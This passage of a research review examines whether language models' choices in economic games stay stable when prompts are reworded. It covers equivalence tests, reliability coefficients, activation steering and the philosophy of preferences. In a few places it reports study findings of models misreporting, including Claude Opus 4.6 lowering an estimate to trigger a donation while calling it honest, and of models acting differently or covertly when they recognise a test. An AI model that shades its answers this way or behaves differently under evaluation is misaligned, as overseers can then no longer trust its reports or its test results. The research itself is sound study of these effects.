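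If rewording lowered the share a model gives from 50% to 40%, the drop would matter to anyone measuring generosity, but it would add less than 0.06 to R-squared. This is because Dong and colleagues recorded gifts in dollars and varied the pot by a factor of eight. A model that gives roughly half will give about $125 from the smallest pot and $1,000 from the largest, a much bigger difference than the one due to wording. If they had recorded the percentage given, the same drop would account for all the variation in this example.

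So we can't conclude from an average gain of 0.034 to 0.076 that wording is unimportant, or from an average distance of 0.525 that it is very important. The example can't be used to determine how large the shifts were. Reporting the average percentage given under each wording would show this.

Some wording effects can also be absent from the gain at all pot sizes, because each extra term raises or lowers all the predictions for one wording by the same amount. If a story made a model more generous with small pots and less generous with large ones, without changing its average gift, that story's term would add nothing to the gain.

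Sampling noise probably inflates the distances as well. Two rules fitted to different samples of replies will differ slightly even if wording has no effect, and some of their predictions will land in different bins. In a robustness check, Dong and colleagues replaced the straight-line rule with more flexible methods, and the average distance rose, reaching 0.611 for a random forest. They suggest that flexible methods may reveal larger differences between wordings, but the gap in prediction error stayed at about 2%, much the same as for the straight line. Sampling noise could also explain the rise. Flexible methods tend to vary more from one sample to the next, which would raise the distance even if wording had no additional effect. Splitting the replies to one wording in half and comparing the rules fitted to each half would show how much distance arises by chance.

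In their dictator game, only the size of the pot varied. If a model always gave half, pot size would predict its gifts perfectly, so a high R-squared from payoffs would not show that the model gives weight to the recipient. The $0.25 prompt from the first section is a better test because it changes how much the recipient gains from each dollar given. The trust and public goods games did vary something similar, since the multiplier on money sent or contributed changed from one round of questions to the next.

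### Model, language and payoff scale

Han and colleagues published a full analysis of variance of their prisoner's dilemma experiment, which used ten payoff multipliers and five languages. They divided up the variation among 250 average cooperation rates, one for each combination of model, language and multiplier.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Model × payoff scale | 17.9% |
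| Model × language | 17.0% |
| Payoff scale | 5.8% |
| Language × payoff scale | 3.6% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Remainder (all three together) | 8.7% |

The 1.5% for language measures only the effect that all the models share, so it can be small even if language matters. If Vietnamese raised cooperation by 20 points in one model and lowered it by 20 points in another, its average effect would be zero, and the whole change would appear in the model × language row. This is roughly what happened with Grok and Claude.

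The same cancellation hides much of the effect of payoff scale. Han and colleagues compared how each pair of models responded across the ten multipliers and found negative correlations in six of the ten pairs, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 (−0.72). Most of the shared effect also comes from Grok. Without it, the share for payoff scale falls from 5.8% to 0.9%, which is not statistically significant, even though each of the other four models responds to the multiplier. The three rows that include payoff scale add up to 27%, which is a better guide than 5.8% to how much the multiplier matters.

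The shares also describe averages over many games, not single decisions. The overall cooperation rate across the five models was about 58%, and the variance of single yes-or-no decisions around that rate is almost six times the variance of the 250 averages. Differences between models therefore account for 45% of the variance between averages but only about 8% of the variance between single decisions.

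Averaging also removes the effect of the personas from the table, because each of the 250 averages contains both personas in equal numbers. Qwen's reversed response to the personas accounts for more than half of the variation in its single decisions.

The study rescaled the penalties but never changed the incentives themselves, so no row in the table, including the one for payoff scale, measures how much of the variation comes from payoffs. Rescaling makes no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties, so the multiplier is part of the presentation, like wording and language. Everything outside the row for model, about 55% of the variation, involves a change that was meant to leave the game the same, although the faulty Arabic and Chinese translations may have altered it.

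To measure how much of the variation comes from payoffs, researchers would have to change the penalties relative to one another. For example, they could raise the penalty for mutual cooperation from 2 to 4 and leave the other three alone. With the original penalties, a player facing a cooperative partner would cooperate only if they gave the partner's penalty more than a quarter of the weight they gave their own. The change would raise that threshold to two thirds. Researchers could then test each version of the game in every language and at every multiplier.

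Even then, a percentage share would depend on how large a change the researchers chose, so it would be more useful to report the effects themselves. If the higher penalty lowered cooperation by 30 points and a paraphrase typically moved it by 3, another researcher could compare those two numbers with results from a different set of wordings.

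## Why does wording move the choices, and does reasoning help?

Wording can change a model's choice because the model recognises a famous game, infers a different norm, guesses what the experimenter wants or misreads the payoffs. Researchers have found signs of all four, often mixed in one experiment. Reasoning before answering makes models more consistent in games with explicit payoff tables, but it has so far made almost no difference on average in games about sharing money.

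### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a famous game's usual answer | Change the payoffs so that the usual answer no longer makes sense | The answer stays the same |
| The model infers which norm applies | Keep the payoffs, change the words, and ask separately how right each action sounds | Choices follow the ratings |
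| The model guesses what the experimenter wants | Keep the game and change what the prompt hints about the experimenter | Choices follow the hints |
| The model misreads the payoffs | Ask the model to state the payoffs under each wording | Choices fit the payoffs it states, even when these are wrong |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a model that recognises a game may fill in the payoffs from memory and so misread the ones in the prompt.

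### Swapping the payoffs

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each prisoner serves one year if both cooperate and three years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. In the flipped version, Ong exchanged the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". Only the action names differ between the two versions, so a player who chooses by the prison terms should choose the opposite word in the flipped one.

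Ong wrote three prompts. The first named the game, and the second dropped the name but kept the prisoners and the two verbs. The third, neutral prompt described a "competition" in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars.

The table shows how often each model cooperated under the standard payoffs and under the flipped ones. Here, cooperating means picking the option that leaves both players better off if both pick it, whatever that option is called. Each figure comes from about 20 runs.

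| Prompt | Reasoning first? | GPT-4o | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | No | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Names the game | Yes | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Drops the name | No | 100% → 70% | 100% → 0% |
| Drops the name | Yes | 100% → 35% | 90% → 15% |
| Neutral terms | No | 75% → 70% | 100% → 90% |
| Neutral terms | Yes | 95% → 100% | 89% → 75% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always answered "cooperate", even when that had become the selfish choice. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and is a well-known strategy for the repeated game, came up in some of their reasoning. When the prompt used neutral terms, both models mostly cooperated, whichever letter stood for cooperation.

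Ong's conclusion that the models adapted only when the terms were abstract holds for Mistral-Nemo but is too strong for GPT-4o. When it answered without reasoning, GPT-4o cooperated in 70% of flipped games both under the neutral prompt and when the prompt only dropped the game's name.

GPT-4o adapted in 7 runs when it reasoned about the unnamed game, compared with 14 when it didn't. In its reasoning, it recognised the game as a prisoner's dilemma but got some of the payoffs wrong, assuming that a lone defector goes free as in the textbook version. Recognising the game seems to have caused the misreading. With so few runs, the gap could be partly chance, and under neutral terms GPT-4o did better with reasoning than without it.

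### When rejecting an offer pays

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested memory in a similar way, using the ultimatum game and twelve open-weight models. Responders received fixed offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. In an altered version, rejecting an offer gave the responder 40 points, so a responder who cared only about its own points would reject any offer below 40.

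Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, did so. It rejected offers of 37 or less in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 in the altered version but accepted 33 and 37. The study calls this a memorised boundary, because people often reject offers below about a third of the pot. But a mild social preference could produce the same choices. If rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, and the responder values each point the proposer gets at an eighth of a point of its own, then accepting 33 is worth 33 + 67/8 = 41.4 and accepting 30 is worth 38.75. The responder would accept 33 and reject 30, because rejecting pays 40. Raising that payment to 60 would separate the two explanations, because a memorised boundary would stay near a third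 of the pot, while a responder with this preference would start accepting at about 54.

Another result is harder to explain by preferences. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs, cooperating always earned a player more than defecting. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, when their partner can no longer retaliate, but in this version defecting earned less even in the final round.

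The study also asked each model, in a separate session, whether it recognised the games, but the answers did not predict how the models played. A model may be able to name a game without relying on what it remembers about it when playing, so asking about recognition is a poor substitute for changing the payoffs.

### The Federal Reserve's allocation games

In a Federal Reserve working paper dated December 2025, Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models on two ways of dividing a pot. In their dictator game, Player A offers a share to Player B, and A keeps everything if B refuses. In their "pie game", A divides the pot in two and B picks either part, so even a selfish A should split it evenly. Models offered roughly half in the pie game, and most also offered large shares in the dictator game, though Gemma 3 offered nothing.

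Some of the explanations suggest that the models answered as if this were an ultimatum game. Phi 4's reason for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Gemma 3's was that the other player would probably take something rather than nothing. Both reasons make sense in an ultimatum game, but in this game the dictator earns most when the other player refuses.

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to the offers. They swap the usual meanings of α and β and report logarithms, so the figures here are converted to the notation used earlier. β, which measures aversion to being ahead, is 1.48 for Phi 4, 3.68 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The human averages they cite for the two parameters are 0.42 and 0.49. They conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do.

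The exact sizes of α and β mean little, because different values of the parameters predict the same offers. The fitted model has three unknowns: α, β and a noise term for how widely offers scatter. The offers determine only two quantities, how quickly offers become rarer below half and how quickly they do so above it. For Phi 4, halving the noise while lowering β from 1.48 to 0.99 and α from 1.82 to 0.66 would leave every predicted probability unchanged. The data support a β above 0.5 for most models, but don't determine how far above.

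### Masking the social context

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a $100,000 position and receives the full market value if the buyer refuses. Offers generally moved towards zero as the prompts became more anonymous and less like dividing a pot. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions.

Based on the models' explanations, Cook and colleagues think masking works partly by steering the models away from research on dictator games. But a trader has no obvious duty to give a buyer money, so a change of norm would produce the same result. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the currency trade and add a sentence saying that it has the structure of a dictator game. If offers rose again, recognition of the game would be the better explanation.

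A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it chose as it did. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. In one example, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was 40 million or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its figure to 36 million, while repeatedly saying that its estimate was honest.

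### Changing the model's internal activations

Researchers can also change a model's offers by altering its internal activations. Cook and colleagues compared the activations when a prompt called the model "a rationally optimizing agent" with those when it called the model "a fair and equitable agent". They used the difference as a control vector, which they added to or subtracted from the activations during play. They built the vector from the currency version, but it also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Adding it moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers at extreme settings.

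The experiment shows that these activations can change offers, but it doesn't show that masking works through them. Researchers could test this by checking whether the currency wording shifts the same activations, and whether reversing the shift restores the original offers.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated which action Llama 3 8B favoured after each of its 32 layers, to see what effect the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" have. The model favoured defecting through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, but fell to 39% after the final layer.

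This late rise remained when they removed the game's name but vanished when they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", so the action words seem to trigger it. The norm explanation would predict this, but a simple association between words could have the same effect. The rise also appears before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training did not create it.

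The internal pattern does not fully explain the model's choices. Presenting the same payoffs as a neutral task made Llama 3 8B far more cooperative, although the pattern hardly changed.

### Pleasing the experimenter and recognising a test

A model may split money evenly because people tend to approve of even splits. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are particularly prone to giving answers that others will view favourably. That study measured bias towards social groups, so it only suggests what might happen in a dictator game.

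In economic games with a pre-filled default answer, Montero-Porras and colleagues found that inviting a model to "select whatever number you prefer" reduced the influence of cooperative defaults as much as that of harmful ones. If the model were acting out of concern for the group, the invitation should have reduced the influence of harmful defaults more. The result fits a model that treats the default as a request and follows it less when the prompt lets it choose.

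Models may also recognise famous economic games as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the activations of six open-weight models to distinguish test questions from ordinary user messages, and did better than chance for each model. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that it had noticed a test, so the lack of such a sign is poor evidence that a model has not recognised one. The activations might also reflect the style of exam questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

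Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers adjusted activations linked to test awareness. Safety-relevant behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied by model. In one study, adding or removing statements about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had at most small effects on open-weight reasoning models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

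These experiments concern safety tests, so they don't show how much recognizing a test affects a model's generosity. To measure this, researchers could ask a model to divide the same sum of money once in a labelled experiment and once as part of an ordinary office task. The consequences would need to be equally real in both versions, because a model could reasonably choose differently if it thought nobody would receive the money.

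### Reasoning and portability

The best evidence on whether reasoning makes choices less dependent on wording comes from Dong and colleagues, who compared models that answered directly with models told to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Reasoning lowered the average distance between the rules fitted under different wordings by about 13%, from 0.373 to 0.326. The table shows the change in each game, where a minus sign means the rule became more portable across wordings.

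| Game | Change in distance with reasoning | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | +0.093 | +21.3% |
| Dictator | +0.012 | +2.4% |
| Trust | −0.044 | −8.1% |
| Public goods | −0.067 | −13.5% |
| Beauty contest | −0.010 | −5.0% |
| Lottery choice | −0.048 | −63.4% |
| Normal form | −0.265 | −79.7% |

About four fifths of the average improvement comes from the normal-form game, which gives the model an explicit payoff table. In the four games about sharing or contributing money, the increases and decreases almost cancel, so the average change is less than 0.002. The distance can exaggerate small shifts in generosity, so we can't tell even from the 21% rise in the ultimatum game how many dollars the offers moved.

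The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. Reasoning raised GPT-4.1-nano's distance in the ultimatum game by 74%. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's distance in the trust game by 20%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 38%.

Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can draw attention to the payoffs or elaborate on the story. In the lottery and normal-form games, the models' reasoning often discussed expected value or strategy. In other games, it focused more on fairness and cooperation, which depend on who the players are. If the other player helped earn the money, for example, there is a reason to offer more, so some of the added variation may be sensible.

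### Models trained to reason

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did well in Dong and colleagues' study. Its distance was 0.049 in lottery choice (the best result from any other model was 0.025), 0.129 in the beauty contest (0.161) and 0.049 in the normal-form game (0.031). In these games, ordinary models also became more portable when they reasoned. But R1 played none of the social-allocation games, so these figures don't show whether its generosity would survive rewording.

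In a dictator game, Cook and colleagues compared Phi 4 with two versions of it trained to reason. All three played as Player A, under instructions written in either the first or the third person. Changing the person moved the average offer by about 9 percentage points in plain Phi 4, 8 in Phi 4 Reasoning and 12 in Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. Training these models to reason did not make their offers clearly more stable.

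An instruction to reason can also change how generous a model appears. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama 3 70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when it reasoned. Neither result shows whether reasoning made the models less sensitive to wording. Testing that would require comparing several wordings with and without reasoning.

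Reasoning models look steadier in some tests outside economic games. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a recent study that found them largely insensitive to whether a prompt described outcomes as gains or losses. The paper itself tested six models that answer directly, and two still showed gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the two wordings when extra information was available. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to rule-based decisions and found no significant shift in o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out shifts of about ten points in either model.

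When a task depends on a rule or a calculation, a reasoning model has a correct answer to find however the task is worded. A dictator game has no correct split, so reasoning can help a model understand the payoffs without settling how much weight to give the other person. Reasoning can still reduce simpler biases. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8's position lock became less common when Won and colleagues let the model reason.

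## How stable must a choice be before it counts as a preference?

How stable a choice must be depends on what researchers want to claim about the model. The claim that one model is more generous than another requires less stability than the claim that a model gives away 40% of the money under any wording. The table lists five standards and the claim each would support.

| Standard | Claim it would support |
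|---|---|
| Exact invariance: identical choice probabilities under every wording | The choices depend only on the payoffs |
| Equivalence: differences smaller than a margin set in advance | Wording matters too little to worry about for this purpose |
| Stable ranking: levels move but the order of the models stays the same | This model is more generous than that one |
| High reliability coefficient | Averages over several wordings dependably tell these models apart |
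| Stability no worse than people's | The model's choices are about as steady as human ones |

Rational choice theory requires exact invariance, which is too strict a standard for a test. A model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so almost any rewording will change them slightly, and with enough replies researchers could detect a shift of half a percentage point. Experiments also can't confirm exact invariance because, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*, data can rule out effects above a certain size but can never establish that an effect is exactly zero.

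### Equivalence within a margin

Suppose a model shares the money in 60 of 100 replies under one wording and in 52 of 100 under another. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +22. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the wording had no effect, because the data are also compatible with a drop of 20 points. If a non-significant difference counted as stability, researchers could make almost any model look stable by collecting fewer replies.

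An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 points, and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 10 points or more and the other to rule out a fall of 10 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the wordings as equivalent for the purpose at hand. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. In the example, the interval runs from −3.5 to 19.5, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

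A difference can also be statistically significant and still small enough to pass. If the model shares in 56% of 2,000 replies under one wording and 52% of 2,000 under the other, the 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6. The wording does affect the model, but by less than 10 points. (The paraphrase check on protection dilemmas described earlier used 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter. With a 90% interval, Kimi K3 would probably just pass at a margin of five points.)

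Testing whether two wordings are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many replies. For a model that shares half the time, a 10-point margin is a Cohen's d of 0.2. According to Lakens's sample-size table, a researcher then needs 429 replies per wording to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when there is truly no difference. A 5-point margin requires 1,713. With ten wordings, all 45 pairs must pass before the researcher can call the whole set equivalent, and the claim covers only those ten.

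When theory and practice offer no guide for setting the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. With 100 observations per group, that is a Cohen's d of about 0.41, or 21 percentage points for a model that shares half the time. This makes sense for experiments on people, who are expensive to recruit, but replies from a model are cheap, so the margin would mostly reflect the budget.

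A better method is to compare the margin with a difference that clearly matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether eight models' scores are equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points. The gap between those models and the next group is 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The study also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. In a dictator game, researchers could compare the margin with the effect of payoffs. If making generosity more expensive lowers sharing by 40 points, a margin of 4 points would allow wording to have at most a tenth of that effect.

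Researchers should not calculate the margin from the results. Any set of data will pass if the margin is wide enough, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes margins calculated this way as bounds on the effects it can exclude, and does not claim equivalence. It also warns that effects too small to exclude could build up over many repetitions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a slightly lower chance of cooperating in the first round could make the partner retaliate, changing the rest of the game.

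### When the ranking holds but the levels move

Suppose three models give away 50%, 40% and 20% of the money under one wording and 40%, 30% and 10% under another. Each model gives less under the second wording, but their ranking stays the same. A researcher could fairly call the first model the most generous of the three, but couldn't say how generous it is.

Rewording a prompt can change how models rank, though. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases that tended to reverse the order of the models. Those tasks were not economic games, but the result shows that researchers need to check a ranking under several wordings before relying on it.

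A model's ranking of outcomes can also look more stable than the trade-offs behind it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving a life or preventing a nuclear war. The models chose under a neutral prompt and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The average correlation between rankings from different contexts was 0.96, yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

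The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed more. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a utility to each outcome and divided one utility by another to get an exchange rate. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The correlation stayed high partly because many comparisons were easy, such as the choice between a nuclear war and a small debt, where hardly any context would make a model prefer the war.

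The same could happen in a dictator game. A model might give up $1 under every wording if the recipient gains $10, but require the recipient to gain at least $2 under one wording and $5 under another. Its choices in the obvious cases would be stable, but the weight it put on the recipient's payoff would differ by a factor of 2.5.

### A dependable average from an unstable model

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing a model's reliability both by repeating a prompt and by rewording it. Generalizability theory, which researchers also use to study exam marking, combines the two kinds of variation in one coefficient:

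G = Vm / (Vm + Vmw/n + Ve/(n r))

Vm is the variance between models' average scores, Vmw is the variance from models reacting differently to the same wordings, and Ve is the variance between replies to the same prompt. The researcher uses n wordings and collects r replies to each. G ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value means that another sample of wordings would probably produce similar differences between the models.

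Suppose the score is a cooperation rate between 0 and 1, with Vm = 0.04, Vmw = 0.04 and Ve = 0.10. With one wording and ten replies, the denominator is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09, so G is 0.44. With ten wordings and ten replies to each, the denominator is 0.04 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.045, and G is 0.89.

| Wordings | Replies per wording | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.89 |

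The last two rows use the same number of replies. Even unlimited replies to a single wording would raise G only to 0.50. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which examines the brands that models recommend, uses this kind of calculation to work out whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

The models' choices can vary a lot with wording even when G is 0.89. Vmw is 0.04 in every row, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model might cooperate 90% of the time under five of the wordings and 50% under the other five. Its average of 70% could be quite dependable, because another ten wordings of the same kinds would give a similar average, even though the model doesn't cooperate 70% of the time under any of the original ten.

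A researcher can also get 0.89 from a single wording by running the same prompt twice, with ten replies per model each time. The expected correlation between the two sets of scores is (0.04 + 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.89. This calculation treats the wording as fixed, so it counts each model's consistent reaction to that wording as part of the model's character. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in essay marking, where agreement between markers looks high partly because everyone has answered the same essay question. The correlation of 0.89 therefore supports a claim only about that prompt, which represents other wordings poorly (G = 0.44).

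G measures how well the scores separate models from one another. If a moral word made every model 15 points more generous, the differences between models would stay the same and G would not change. For claims about absolute levels, researchers add the variance that all models share, Vw:

Φ = Vm / (Vm + (Vw + Vmw)/n + Ve/(n r))

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both versions and calls them relative and absolute reliability. With Vw = 0.02 in the example, Φ is 0.36 for one wording and 0.85 for ten.

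Both coefficients also depend on which models the researcher includes. Adding some extremely selfish and some extremely generous models might raise Vm from 0.04 to 0.16. G with one wording would then rise from 0.44 to 0.76, even though no model had become less sensitive to wording. For describing a single model, a more informative measure is how much its own choices vary between wordings.

### Is "no worse than people" good enough?

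People's choices also depend on wording, yet researchers still say people have social preferences. One could therefore let a model's choices shift as much as people's do, such as by the eight-point gap between giving and taking in the experiments that Flage pooled. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets a margin this way for models that label data. It replaces one human labeller with a model and tests whether agreement within the group changes by less than a fraction of the normal variation between people.

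This standard suits researchers who want to use models in place of human participants, though the models' shifts should match people's in direction as well as size. It is less suitable for models that make decisions for users, because a widely used model that reacts to a loaded word could make the same mistake for everyone who uses that word, while a person who reacts to it affects only their own decisions.

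The comparison should also use percentage points rather than Cohen's d. Human dictators' gifts vary so much that a shift of eight points is a d of only 0.26. If a model's gifts under one wording had a standard deviation of two points, the same shift would be a d of 4. The model would look 15 times as sensitive to wording, even though the recipient's payoff changed by the same amount.

### A model that always gives the same answer

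A model that splits the money evenly whatever the prompt says meets the standards of exact invariance, equivalence and human-level stability. Researchers therefore also need evidence that its choices change with the payoffs before they call those choices a social preference.

Always splitting evenly could be a sincere commitment to a rule, but the rule would then be about the split itself and give no weight to what the recipient ends up with. Researchers can say that such a model reliably splits evenly without calling it fair or generous.

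Position lock can also make a model look more balanced than it is. Won and colleagues scored how decisive each model was in their value dilemmas, from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06 when it answered with a single letter and 0.63 through a different connection that let it reason. They argue that the 0.06 measured the model's attachment to a letter, so researchers should rule out that bias before interpreting a low score as neutrality. They do not claim that 0.63 is the model's true score.

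### Can a preference depend on the frame?

A model might have settled preferences that differ from one context to another. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare two countries on questions such as which was more democratic or had better "vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the prompt changed the results significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the context did so in 22 of 60. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30, so there is little sign that paraphrasing mattered, but without an equivalence test this does not show that it had no effect.

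Context also shifted the five models' choices in the same way. Compared with its own average, each model favoured poorer regions more when writing a video script and richer regions more under the neutral prompt. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a set of preferences, one for each context, and that the neutral prompt is just another context. They did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user wants.

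Philosophers disagree about whether preferences that depend on framing can be rational. Suppose a dictator would rather keep $10 than split it evenly, but would rather split it evenly than leave the other person with nothing. The dictator knows that keeping the $10 and leaving the other person with nothing are the same act. According to the principle of invariance, these preferences are mistaken, because one act cannot be both better and worse than an even split.

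In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) respond to Bermúdez, who argues that such "quasi-cyclical" preferences can be rational. They think he confuses preferences over whole outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their view, the dictator likes having money and dislikes depriving somebody else, and must trade one against the other. Each description draws attention to one side of that trade-off, but neither gives the dictator's preference over the whole outcome.

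*Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that each preference holds only if other things are equal. It adds that framing effects can be rational without violating the invariance principle if frames themselves count as objects of choice. "Keep $10" and "leave the other person with nothing" would then be two different options.

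That move preserves the principle, but like language-based utility, it can fit any set of choices unless researchers decide before the experiment which parts of a description belong to the option.

Sometimes the wording is clearly part of the option. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models choose between questions and then answer the one they chose. The models preferred well-written questions. Answering a clear question is a different task from answering a garbled one, so a model can reasonably prefer one to the other. In a dictator game, by contrast, paraphrasing doesn't change how much money the recipient gets.

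A claim that a model has a frame-dependent preference should also yield testable predictions. If "steal" activates one preference and "boost" another, the model should choose consistently across paraphrases of the "steal" version and across paraphrases of the "boost" version. If its choices vary as much among paraphrases of the "steal" version as between the two versions, there is no reason to think that each word activates a separate preference. Researchers could also put both descriptions in one prompt and say that they refer to the same act. A model with a settled way of weighing them should make the same choice whichever description comes first.

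### What kind of thing is a preference?

Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, which avoids questions about whether models feel anything. They measured consistency by counting cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models produced fewer cycles. But a model can avoid cycles within each wording and still rank the options differently when the wording changes, so counting cycles can't replace testing whether preferences survive rewording.

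Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences are real states, not just patterns of choice, and that scientists infer them from behaviour much as physicists infer electrons. On a functionalist version of this view, a state is a preference if its role is to motivate choices in combination with beliefs. The state can be made of any material, so the view does not exclude software.

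Guala's *Preferences* shows that people with different preferences can make the same choice because of what they believe. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different mechanisms can produce them in both individuals and committees.

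A choice can also change while the preference stays the same, as when Tony learns that Pizza Vesuvio is open and changes his choice. The same may be true of a model that cooperates more when a game is called the "Community Game". On this account, researchers should require stable choices only when the new wording doesn't change the relevant beliefs, so surface changes to a dictator game are a better test than renaming a prisoner's dilemma.

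In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke explains what playing the role of a preference would involve. In his example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing Aerosmith and 80 for hearing Beyoncé. For the functionalist, something inside Eve must correspond to each number. If the Aerosmith number changed, her choices from every menu of songs and gambles would have to change to match, and so would her excitement or disappointment at the result.

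In a dictator game, the corresponding number would be the weight the model puts on the recipient's payoff. Raising it should make the model more generous at every price of giving and under every paraphrase. Cook and colleagues' control vector, which shifted offers in both the currency trade and the ordinary dictator game, is a small step towards testing this. They would also need to check that the altered model still responded sensibly to the price of giving.

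Clarke warns that without restrictions on what counts as an internal variable, functionalism reduces to the claim that an agent has certain dispositions to respond to certain inputs. That would be enough for many practical purposes, since an invariance battery measures those dispositions. Evidence about internal states would be more useful for predicting how a model will respond to untested wordings.

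### Is every cut-off arbitrary?

None of these philosophical accounts gives a numerical cut-off. A margin of 10 points or a G of 0.8 is a convention, and a model that moves by 9.9 points is practically the same as one that moves by 10.1. But researchers can still base a cut-off on the practical effect of a shift. If a company uses a model to divide $1,000 a day between two charities, a five-point shift moves $50 a day from one charity to the other, and the company can decide whether that matters.

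Researchers can also publish the estimate and its interval, so that readers can apply margins that suit their purposes. For example, they might report that a model gives between 38% and 42% under paraphrases, and between 20% and 60% when the recipient's relationship to the model changes. This is more useful than a verdict on whether the model has a preference.

### Do stable measures predict behaviour elsewhere?

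If a model has a social preference, its choices in a game should help predict what it does in other settings. Results from people give reason for caution. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared participants' choices in several games with their behaviour outside the laboratory and their reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained neither well. In the earlier studies the paper reviewed, the average correlation between choices in games and behaviour in the field was 0.14.

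Unreliable measurement lowers such correlations. If a game score has a reliability of 0.44, its correlation with any other behaviour can be at most about 0.67 (the square root of 0.44), even if the underlying traits match perfectly. A reliability of 0.89 raises that limit to 0.94. *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020) therefore combined each person's choices over many trials with different payoffs before comparing them with donations and other reported behaviour. Averaging a model's choices over different wordings could help in the same way, but unreliable games alone probably don't explain a correlation as low as 0.14.

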